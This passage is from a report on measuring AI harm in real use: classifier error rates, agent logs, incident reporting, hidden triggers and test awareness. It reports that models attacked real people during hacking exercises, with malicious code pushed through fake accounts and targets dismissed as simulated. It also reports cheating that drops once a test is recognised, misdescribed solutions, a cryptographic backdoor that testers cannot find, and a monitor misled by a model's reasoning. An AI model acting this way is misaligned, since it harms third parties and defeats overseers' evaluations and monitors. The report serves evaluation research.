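Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It raises 90 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. Harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than 0.009% of harmless conversations.

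A second check on the flagged conversations can remove most of the false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, 81 real cases and ten false alarms remain. This estimate assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but two language models may well misread the same conversation in the same way.

The number of alarms is therefore a poor measure of how much harm there is, but a provider can correct it by rearranging the earlier formula for grader errors. If *r* is the share of conversations flagged, *s* the share of harmful ones caught and *w* the share of harmless ones wrongly flagged, the true harmful share, *f*, is

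$$f = \frac{r-w}{s-w}$$

In the example, 1,090 alarms in a million make *r* equal to 0.109%. Subtracting 0.1% and dividing by 89.9% gives the correct rate of 0.01%, or 100 in a million.

The correction depends on accurate values of *s* and *w*. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers had been wrongly flagging résumés, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons. If a new edition of the game raised *w* from 0.1% to 0.11% without anyone noticing, the classifier would raise about 1,190 alarms per million conversations, and the formula would give 211 harmful conversations instead of the actual 100. If *w* fell to 0.09% instead, the formula would give minus 11.

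Measuring *w* to within 0.01 percentage points would require people to label about 380,000 harmless conversations, and the estimate of harm could still be anywhere from about zero to 200 in a million. Someone who knows neither error rate can't rule out that all 1,090 alarms are false.

When harm is rare, it is better to have people read the flagged conversations. If they confirm 90 cases and the classifier catches 90% of real cases, the total is 90 divided by 0.9, or 100, and the estimate no longer depends on *w*. The catch rate is still hard to measure, because the ten missed cases are among nearly 999,000 unflagged conversations, and a random sample of 10,000 of those would probably contain none.

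Anthropic looked for cases its safety classifiers had missed by having Claude rate a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then comparing the average rating in each group of conversations with the share the classifiers had flagged. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they didn't, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and had flagged only 31% of a group of unrestricted role-play conversations on sensitive themes. This method takes little effort, but it uses Claude's ratings as the ground truth, so it can't find harm that both Claude and the classifiers overlook.

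Classifier errors also distort counts of much more common things. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared a model's labels with human labels for 3,000 messages. The model found 92% of the political messages, but only 77% of the messages it labeled political were. It would therefore report about 119 political messages for every 100 real ones. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) reported a larger error for conversations in which users were mainly expressing themselves rather than asking for information or getting something done. Its classifier found 78% of these, but only 35% of the conversations it put in this category belonged there, so it would report about 223 for every 100 real ones. That check used only 194 conversations, so the size of the error is uncertain. Both studies published their error rates, so readers can correct the counts, which they can't do when a provider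 publishes only a percentage.

### What an agent's log has to contain

An agent can do harm that doesn't show in its answer. Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicate files from a shared folder, and the agent deletes a signed contract. Its last message says that it has removed 40 duplicates. To find out what happened, an investigator needs much more than the conversation:

| Record | What it can help settle |
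|---|---|
| Every tool call and its result | Whether the agent deleted the contract or a later program did |
| Permissions and approvals | Whether it was allowed to delete files, and whether a person approved this step |
| Versions of the model, instructions and tools | Whether a recent update is to blame |
| Identity of the agent instance | Which of several running copies did it, and for whom |
| Memory and documents it read | Whether an old note or a planted instruction misled it |
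| Reasoning text | How it came to treat the contract as a duplicate |

The reasoning text needs some caution, since a model's account of its reasons can be wrong. The other entries are records of what happened.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends logging the inputs and outputs of each component separately, including those of filters and the code that interprets the model's answers. An investigator can then tell whether the model requested the wrong file or the surrounding software misread a correct request. Each entry also needs a time, a session number and an identifier for the component that produced it.

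*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) also calls for logging the agent's memory and how much freedom the user had given it. Text that misled the agent may exist only briefly, so the log has to capture it at the time. A version number is enough for instructions that never change during a task, but the log needs a full copy of any memory the agent can rewrite.

Storing a full copy of every model input takes a lot of space. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, and the software sends the model 50,000 tokens of accumulated text at each one. At four bytes per token, the full inputs take up about 40 megabytes. A company running 10,000 such tasks would store 400 gigabytes a day. If each step adds only 1,000 new tokens, storing just the additions cuts this to about 8 gigabytes, but investigators then have to reconstruct each full input, and one missing piece can make every later input wrong. *Beyond Predictable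 Paths* lists efficient storage as an unsolved problem.

The privacy risk may be harder to reduce. When an agent sorts email, its log can include messages from people who never chose to use it. Replacing names with numbers gives limited protection because the times and details of an agent's actions can be enough to identify its user, as Rao and colleagues note. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests putting a redacted log in the first report and giving investigators a fuller one if the case warrants it. This works only if the company keeps the full log long enough for someone to notice the harm.

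### Donated conversations

Outsiders can ask users for their chat histories instead of relying on the provider. European data protection law gives people a right to copies of their personal data. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used this right to obtain their ChatGPT histories, which they donated to researchers. The files include the time of each message and the model that answered it, so researchers can compare versions without OpenAI's help. The Center for Humane Technology warns that collecting data this way is slow, expensive and limited to fairly small groups.

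People who donate data may also differ from other users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, were more likely to donate if they were single, had used chatbots for longer or confided in them more, and less likely if they were heavy users or had higher well-being. The researchers adjusted for this by modelling each person's chance of donating, but that corrects only for the factors the model includes. By contrast, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found almost identical ChatGPT use among 425 people who agreed to a follow-up donation and 342 who didn't. But all of them were established users whose ChatGPT activity the researchers could already measure, so the comparison leaves out people who would never share such data.

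*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) is the most ambitious use of donated chat histories for monitoring so far. The researchers paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, which ran from December 2022 to February 2026. Software on each person's computer removed names and email addresses first. The histories included 15,555 conversations about health. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, and the researchers called a conversation high-risk if its worst reply scored 3 or less. In each country, between 21% and 26% of the health conversations were high-risk.

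They then gave Gemini a summary of any relevant information the user had revealed in earlier conversations. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe were then rated high-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed the most, since fasting or lifting heavy weights may be fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder or a recent operation. A safety classifier that reads one conversation at a time would miss these risks.

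More surprisingly, the high-risk share rose in all four countries from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, then to GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. It fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2, though the samples were small. The rise held after the researchers adjusted for country and type of question, and also among people who had used successive models.

This doesn't establish that the advice got worse. People may have brought harder problems to newer models, and the scoring rule makes long conversations look riskier. If every reply has a 2% chance of a low score, a conversation with five replies has about a 10% chance of being rated high-risk, and one with 15 has about a 26% chance. The researchers suggest longer conversations as a possible cause.

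One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in each, which suggests that Gemini rarely raised false alarms. But nobody measured how many unsafe replies it missed, no clinician scored the replies, and the study can't show whether anyone came to harm. The study is still much better evidence about real health advice than a test with invented patients, and OpenAI had no part in choosing what the researchers could see.

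Collections of public conversations cost less and cover more systems. The AI Observatory, which Guo describes, combines seven earlier datasets into 24,521 conversations with 52 models, all from 2023 to 2025. *sharetrawl* has 244,484 conversations that people made public through share links on nine platforms, and adds more every week. According to its documentation, other public collections run 6 to 12 months behind current use and often leave out harmful answers. *sharetrawl* is therefore useful for finding new kinds of failure, but it can't show how common they are, because people tend to share conversations they find funny or shocking.

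### Complaints and flaw reports

User complaints can be the earliest sign of trouble, as they were when Claude's answers got worse in August 2025. But users complain only about failures they recognise. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined high-risk health conversations by hand and found that in a quarter of them, ChatGPT had endorsed unhealthy behaviour or encouraged people to rely on it instead of seeking help. Some of those users may have rated the answers positively.

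A provider's terms may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) argues that a broad reading of such terms can discourage researchers from testing for flaws at all. It proposes that providers promise not to sue researchers who follow published rules. Software companies already make similar promises in bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding security holes.

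Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose disclosure programmes of this kind for AI that cover more than security. They also want a shared system for sending each report to everyone it affects, because a trick that gets round one model's safety rules often works on others. A researcher who tells only one provider may leave the rest exposed. Practitioners at the 2025 NIST workshops were still unsure where to send reports about a model's behaviour, as opposed to ordinary security holes.

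### Why incident counts don't give rates

Several public databases collect reports of harm from AI. Rao and colleagues list the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the AI Incident Database and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Incident Tracker. Each has its own criteria for inclusion, and there is no settled definition of an AI incident, so their totals aren't comparable. One workshop participant complained that incidents "are so dependent on news coverage".

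The number of incidents in the news depends on three quantities:

$$\text{reported incidents} = N \times h \times q$$

Here *N* is the number of times people use AI, *h* is the share of uses that cause harm, and *q* is the share of harmful cases that journalists report. Suppose that a billion uses in one year cause 1,000 harms and journalists report 2% of them, so the database gains 20 incidents. The next year, use doubles and the risk per use halves, so there are again 1,000 harms. But journalists now cover AI more and report 6% of the harms, so the database gains 60 incidents. Someone looking at a chart of these incidents could conclude that AI had become three times as dangerous, even though the risk per use had halved.

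Knowing *N* would not fix this, because *q* also varies with the type of harm. A chatbot that praises Hitler in public makes headlines within hours. The donors in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study had about 3,400 high-risk health conversations in private, and any harm that followed would have looked like ordinary illness.

Incident databases are still valuable for showing what can go wrong. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure is possible, and a tester can turn it into a test and measure how often it happens. For that, the report has to let someone else repeat the event. It needs:

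- the product or endpoint, the model name and the exact time, with the time zone
- the whole conversation as text, including earlier turns, files and any known instructions
- the settings, type of account and country, and whether memory or web search was on
- for an agent, its tools, permissions and actions
- the number of attempts, and how many of them produced the failure
- what happened afterwards, and how the reporter knows
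- the request number, if the service gives one, so that the provider can find its own log

A screenshot of the worst answer contains almost none of the information an incident report needs. Even when a report is complete, one failed attempt to reproduce the event is weak evidence against it. If a failure occurs once in 50 tries, ten tries will miss it 82% of the time, and about 150 are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it. The provider may also have changed the system since the event, in which case the provider's log may be the only remaining evidence.

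## Rare behaviours and models that recognise tests

A clean test result doesn't show that a behaviour never happens. If a system does something harmful once in every 5,000 answers, there is about a 14% chance that a test of 10,000 answers won't contain a single case. In general, if each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all pass is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

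$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if a system shows no failures in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 10,000 clean trials, the limit is 3 in 10,000. If people use the system 100 million times a day, that result is still compatible with 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. It takes about three million trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour at least once. At one cent per answer, those trials cost $30,000, not including grading.

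The rule also holds only if the grader notices every failure. If the grader catches only 80% of them, the limit after 10,000 clean trials rises to 3.75 in 10,000. Repeated prompts weaken the result much more. If the 10,000 answers come from 100 prompts, and the behaviour depends entirely on the prompt, the test shows only that fewer than about 3% of prompts trigger it. Finally, the test questions must resemble the ones people really ask, and no formula can correct for a mismatch.

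### Triggers that tests seldom contain

A trigger is a condition in the input that brings out behaviour the system does not otherwise show. It can be something quite ordinary. One example from Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, is a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow. Someone who lives in a snowy region will drive in those conditions on nearly every trip. Srivastava calculates how wrong a tester can be in this position, using four quantities:

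- *ε* is the share of test inputs that contain the trigger
- *δ* is the share of inputs in real use that contain it
- *m* is the number of tests
- *L* is how much more harm the system does, on average, when the trigger is present, on a scale from 0 to 1

The tester draws *m* random inputs from the test data, looks at the outputs, and estimates the average harm in real use. Whatever method the tester uses, there is a system for which the expected error is at least

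$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

The proof compares a safe system with an unsafe one that behaves identically until the trigger appears. The chance that none of the *m* tests contains the trigger is (1 − *ε*)*ᵐ*. When that happens, the tester has the same evidence about both systems and can only guess which one it is, and is wrong half the time. The true levels of harm differ by *δL*, and an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least half that difference. Multiplying the two halves gives the quarter in the formula.

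Suppose the trigger appears in one test input in 100,000 (*ε* = 0.00001) but in 20% of real use (*δ* = 0.2), and the system always fails when it appears (*L* = 1). With 10,000 tests, the bound is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{4}(1-0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.05 \times 0.905 \approx 0.045$$

The safe system never fails, while the unsafe one fails in a fifth of real uses. Yet 10,000 tests have a 90% chance of containing no trigger at all. Any estimate based on the test results will have an expected error of at least 4.5 percentage points for at least one of the two systems. A tester who reports zero risk whenever the tests come back clean will be right if the system is safe, but 20 points too low if it is unsafe. The tester would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once.

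### Triggers that are hard to search for

Srivastava shows that, in the worst case, testers who choose each question based on earlier answers do no better than testers who pick questions at random. If the triggers are scattered without any pattern among all possible inputs, every question has the same small chance of hitting one.

Triggers scattered in this way are also rare in real use, which makes this result less alarming. With the numbers above, the guaranteed error falls from 0.045 to about 0.000002. Real triggers also tend to have a pattern that testers can anticipate. For example, if they know that the car will be sold in Norway, they can test it in snow.

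Cryptography can hide a trigger from testers even if the trigger is common in real use. Srivastava's construction uses a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. The model checks whether two parts of its input match under this function, and misbehaves if they do. Someone with the key can trigger this misbehaviour throughout real use by attaching a matching code to every request. A tester without the key has to guess the code, and has no realistic chance of finding it in any feasible number of guesses.

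The construction depends on cryptographic assumptions that are standard but unproven. It also requires that the tester can't calculate the function at all, because anyone able to calculate it could pick a code and work out which request matched it. More importantly, somebody has to build the check into the model and then add codes to real traffic. The result is therefore about sabotage, and it gives no reason to think a model would develop such a trigger by accident.

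Srivastava's other results are also worst cases, and the paper says they don't imply that typical models behave this way. The results assume that the unsafe system is indistinguishable from the safe one whenever the trigger is absent. Ordinary faults usually leave more clues. For example, a model that gives dangerous advice about one medicine may give slightly odd advice about similar ones, and a tester who notices can ask more questions. Probes that read a model's internal activity can also get around the limit, but they need white-box access.

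### What sampling real use adds

The most important assumption for monitoring is that the tester can't sample real use. If the tester can, the problem in the example almost disappears. If 20% of real conversations contain the trigger, a random sample of 14 has a 96% chance of including at least one that does. Even the cryptographic trigger would show up in the first conversation anyone checked, because every real request carries the code. Replaying recent conversations through an unreleased model provides some of this benefit before release, but those conversations can't contain a trigger that appears only afterwards.

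Real use also provides far more trials than any test. A service used 100 million times a day will produce a one-in-a-million failure about 100 times a day. These failures are still hard to find, because classifiers miss some of them and raise false alarms, and outsiders seldom have access to the logs.

Monitoring finds failures only after they have affected someone. That may be acceptable for a wrong date in an essay, but not for an agent that has wiped a hospital's records. Logs also can't reveal a trigger that hasn't occurred yet, such as a date next year or a tool the provider hasn't connected.

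A behaviour may also depend on an opportunity that seldom comes up. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, checked whether coding assistants would sabotage safety research. UK AISI noted that its methods might miss a sophisticated model that attempted sabotage only when confident of success. Months of logs with no sign of sabotage would not rule out such a model either, if no good opportunity had arisen.

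### How researchers measure test awareness

Test awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. It can produce an especially difficult version of Srivastava's problem. If a model misbehaves only when a situation looks real, the trigger may be rare in tests and almost always present in use.

The simplest way to measure test awareness is to count how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning text, but this misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. Researchers can also ask the model afterwards what the task was for, although the question itself may prompt suspicion. The two methods can give very different figures, as they did in a set of simulated hacking exercises with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in only 2% of runs did the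 model consider in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its conduct. When the researchers asked afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, the model identified such a test 45% of the time.

Developers can also look inside the model. In the system card for Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic called the rates of test awareness significant and said that the model did not always put this awareness into words. For Claude Sonnet 5, released the same month, Anthropic reported significantly higher rates of stated test awareness than in earlier models.

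*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports still higher figures from November for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic runs automated audits that put the model in many test situations. An investigating system with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence links test awareness to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

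Test awareness can greatly reduce the number of trials that count as evidence. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 43% of them. If 10,000 trials show no bad behaviour, only 5,700 of them are evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 5.3 in 10,000 on its rate of bad behaviour in those cases, instead of 3 in 10,000. If the model recognises 99% of tests, only 100 trials count and the limit is 3 in 100. Outside testers can't make this correction reliably because they can't see how often the model recognises a test without saying so.

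### Saying "this is a test" and acting differently

A model can recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise, which is called evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks for this in its published principles for Claude, under which the model can point out that it may be in a test but should behave as if the consequences could be real.

How often a model recognises tests doesn't show how much recognising them changes its behaviour. Suppose a model recognises 43% of tests and misbehaves in 1% of those, but in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise. Its overall rate of misbehaviour is 6.1%, the same as that of a model that misbehaves 6.1% of the time whether or not it recognises the test. If real use resembles the unrecognised tests, the first model will misbehave there about 10% of the time and the second 6.1%. This is why cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives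 little indication of how much test awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Even a score of 6 or more shows only that awareness influenced some choice, which might have been a minor one.

Evaluators can better measure how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by running the same scenario with and without a sign that it is a test, which requires only black-box access. Comparing the tests a model recognised with those it didn't isn't enough, because contrived scenarios are easier to recognise and may also give the model stronger reasons to misbehave.

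*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task with an obvious chance to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The study took a couple of days and used a single scenario for this comparison, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But a 27-point drop is hard to dismiss, and detecting one that large would take only about 35 runs with the line and 35 without. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% would take about 435 of each.

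Fable 5.2 had also looked exceptionally honest on a wider set of cheating tests. Its average cheating rate was about 10%, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But peralice looked more closely and found that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed some of its solutions. It also exploited flaws in a programming task that wasn't designed to catch cheating, and it seemed to lie and exploit weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 did. Its cheating rate may therefore have been low partly because it recognised a familiar kind of cheating test.

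The version without the extra line doesn't measure behaviour in real use either, because Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in some of those runs. If it did, the rate with no suspicion would be higher than 34%.

### The July 2026 incident and its replay

In July 2026, UK AISI tested how well models could hack by having each one try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally block hacking were off. In 9 of its 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. On July 28 the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

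In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Nobody accepted the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, took 2 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that the institute found.

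Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In August the institute still didn't know "to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test scenario", as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). If the model really had believed this, better information should have stopped it.

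Järviniemi and colleagues at UK AISI tested this by replaying the run. During a long task, software condenses the model's earlier work into a summary to save space. They took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue while another model imitated its tools, so that nothing it did could reach the internet. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether continuing would harm a real person.

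After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would do harm. But even with all 16, it continued the attack, or its preparations for one, in every run. Adding a section that explicitly ruled out an attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. This gap between the models' answers and their actions varied with the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but slight or absent for the others. Asking a model what it would consider harmful is evidently a poor substitute for watching what it does during a long task.

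Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it sometimes cited dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model that year. The researchers identified 15 types of invalid argument, all for the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. They suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours whatever conclusion lets it finish the task, but their evidence for this cause is indirect because they had no access to the details of its training.

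In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to have no internet connection. During the incident involving Mythos 5, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. But when researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the preceding work, they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic had said in July that Claude attacked because it believed its targets were part of the exercise. In the September assessment, the company said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had written.

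These results make it harder to interpret any count of how often a model mentions a test or simulation. The model may be using the claim as an excuse for something it was going to do anyway. Models also make such claims when no test is taking place. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often a model showed awareness of a simulation in the company's own internal work.

### Whether newer models behave better

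UK AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out how common the behaviour was, and ran eight models through them several times each. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
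| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models scored zero for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it found no way to carry out an attack, so an easier target might have produced a different result. Opus 5.5 mostly treated an attack as off limits, which is more reassuring. Its 300 runs without an attack put an upper limit of about 1% on its attack rate if the runs are independent. But they cover only 100 scenarios, so the limit could be closer to 3% if the behaviour depends mainly on the scenario.

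A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort these rates in either direction. A model that thinks its targets are fake may attack them more freely than it would attack real ones, which makes the measured rate too high. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate is hard to interpret. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also reports that, in tests before its public release, the model attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A model that suspects someone is checking its conduct may instead hold back, which makes the rate too low. The newer Claude models suspected such a check far more often than Mythos 5 did.

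Anthropic and UK AISI agree that the newer Claude models attacked less but differ on why. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while UK AISI can't rule out that the models were being careful because they recognised a test. Anthropic has some evidence for its view, having found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test kept separate from the training. That makes training a plausible part of the explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain outside a test.

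The rates also depend heavily on the test. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In UK AISI's exercise, the rates were 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The exercises and definitions differed, so both sets of figures could be right. Mythos 5 was the worst Claude model in both, which suggests that such tests are better for ranking models than for predicting how often they will misbehave.

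### How far test results apply to real use

Mythos 5 is a good argument against relying on tests. Before its release, Anthropic's behavioural tests found it roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and better aligned than other developers' models. The company later acknowledged that these tests had given no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that seen in the incidents. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and also gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. By the release of Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

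Tests can also exaggerate the danger. The incidents happened when models had been told to hack and were running without their usual safeguards. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and found that the hacking safeguards on its public model would have blocked the three main incidents it investigated.

However, the incidents also weaken the most common reason for dismissing a bad test result, that the model had recognised that nothing was at stake. Mythos 5 wrote that its targets were simulated when they were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. That seems right, because a bad result shows at least that the model can misbehave and will do so under some conditions, and the model's statement that it is in a simulation does not guarantee that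 those conditions exist only in tests.

A good test result is weaker evidence when a model can recognise tests, because a model that is cautious only during tests will get the same result as one that is always cautious. The result is more convincing if the model behaves equally well when the tester adds or removes signs of a test, and when the prompts come from real conversations. Without that evidence, a fall in misbehaviour from one version to the next could mean only that the newer version is better at recognising tests.

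Monitoring after release avoids some of these problems, but a model's bad reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced them that the environment was simulated. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour.

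## Providers that recognise the auditor

Even if a model can't recognise a test, the company that serves it may recognise the tester and give them different answers. The best-documented case comes from online advertising. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Meta had worked out how Japanese regulators were searching for scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and had removed the ads those searches would find (republished in Carrier Management, 2025).

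Anyone can search Meta's Ad Library by keyword. According to internal documents seen by Reuters, Meta feared in 2024 that Japan would force it to verify the identity of every advertiser. It knew that regulators were using library searches as a "simple test" of how well it dealt with scams. Staff listed the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users most often used to find scam ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. One memo recorded fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days. Japan did not adopt the rule. Meta then added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the United States, Europe and India.

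Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that there was nothing misleading about this, because the company was also removing the ads from its platforms. He said that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform, and that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

The deletions removed real scams, but they also made the regulators' searches useless as a measure of the rest. Suppose a country has 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' usual searches find 500 of them. Deleting those 500 reduces the number of scam ads by only 5%, but the same searches now find none.

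On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, by doing too little about scam ads. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Smalley's *European Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission's announcement focused on how Meta assessed and reduced the risk, so the announcement doesn't settle the argument about the library searches.

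An AI provider could do something similar with less effort. It sees the account, network address and full text of every request, and it can send those it recognises as an auditor's to a better model or a stricter filter. Most research on this problem uses mathematics and simulated providers, so it shows what a dishonest provider could do but gives little evidence of how often any provider does it.

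### How two altered answers can hide an unfair gap

Suppose a provider sells an AI system that approves or refuses loans, and a regulator wants to know whether it treats two groups alike. The regulator sends in applications from both groups and calculates the gap in approval rates:

$$d = p_1 - p_0$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the shares of each group's applications that the system approves. The provider passes if they differ by at most a tolerance *ε*. This measure, called demographic parity, ignores any real differences in applicants' ability to repay, but an auditor can compute it from the system's answers alone.

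The regulator sends 400 applications, 200 from each group. The system approves 120 from the first group and 98 from the second, so the gap is 0.60 − 0.49 = 0.11. If the tolerance is 0.10, the provider fails. But if it recognises the audit and changes two refusals in the second group to approvals, the gap falls to 0.10 and it passes. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, show that a provider has to alter at least

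$$m = (|d| - \varepsilon)\,n_{\min}$$

answers, rounded up, where *n*ₘᵢₙ is the number of queries from the smaller group. In the example, this is 0.01 × 200 = 2. If only 40 of the 400 applications came from the smaller group, one altered answer could be enough.

The regulator can't find those two answers by studying the other 398. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor whose only source is the audit interface can't distinguish altered answers that meet the standard from honest compliance. The provider knows the questions and what the auditor will calculate from the answers. Some set of answers must be able to pass, or every provider would fail and the audit would be pointless. The provider can send that set, and the auditor receives exactly what a fair system might have sent. Asking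 more questions doesn't help, because the provider can alter those answers too.

Every defence therefore depends on the auditor having some information that the provider doesn't know or can't control.

### Knowing the likely answers

An auditor can collect cases for which the right decision is already known and count how often the provider's answers disagree with it. Too many disagreements suggest that the provider has altered its answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that the auditor must keep these cases private. A provider that had them could choose answers that look fair and also match the known decisions well enough to avoid suspicion.

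Even a private collection leaves room to cheat, because the auditor has to tolerate the mistakes that an honest provider's system would make. Suppose the auditor tolerates 80 errors in 400 answers and the provider's real system makes 60. The provider can then change another 20 right answers to wrong ones, which is enough to hide a gap of 0.10 between two groups of 200.

The researchers simulated such audits with celebrity photos and US employment data, and found that providers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When they increased the number of queries from 100 to 5,000, the gap a provider could hide shrank to almost nothing for the easiest task, judging whether someone in a photo was smiling. In the other three cases it did not, however many queries the auditor sent. Even the best systems make many errors on a hard task, so the auditor has to tolerate more errors.

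### Comparing the audit with what users see

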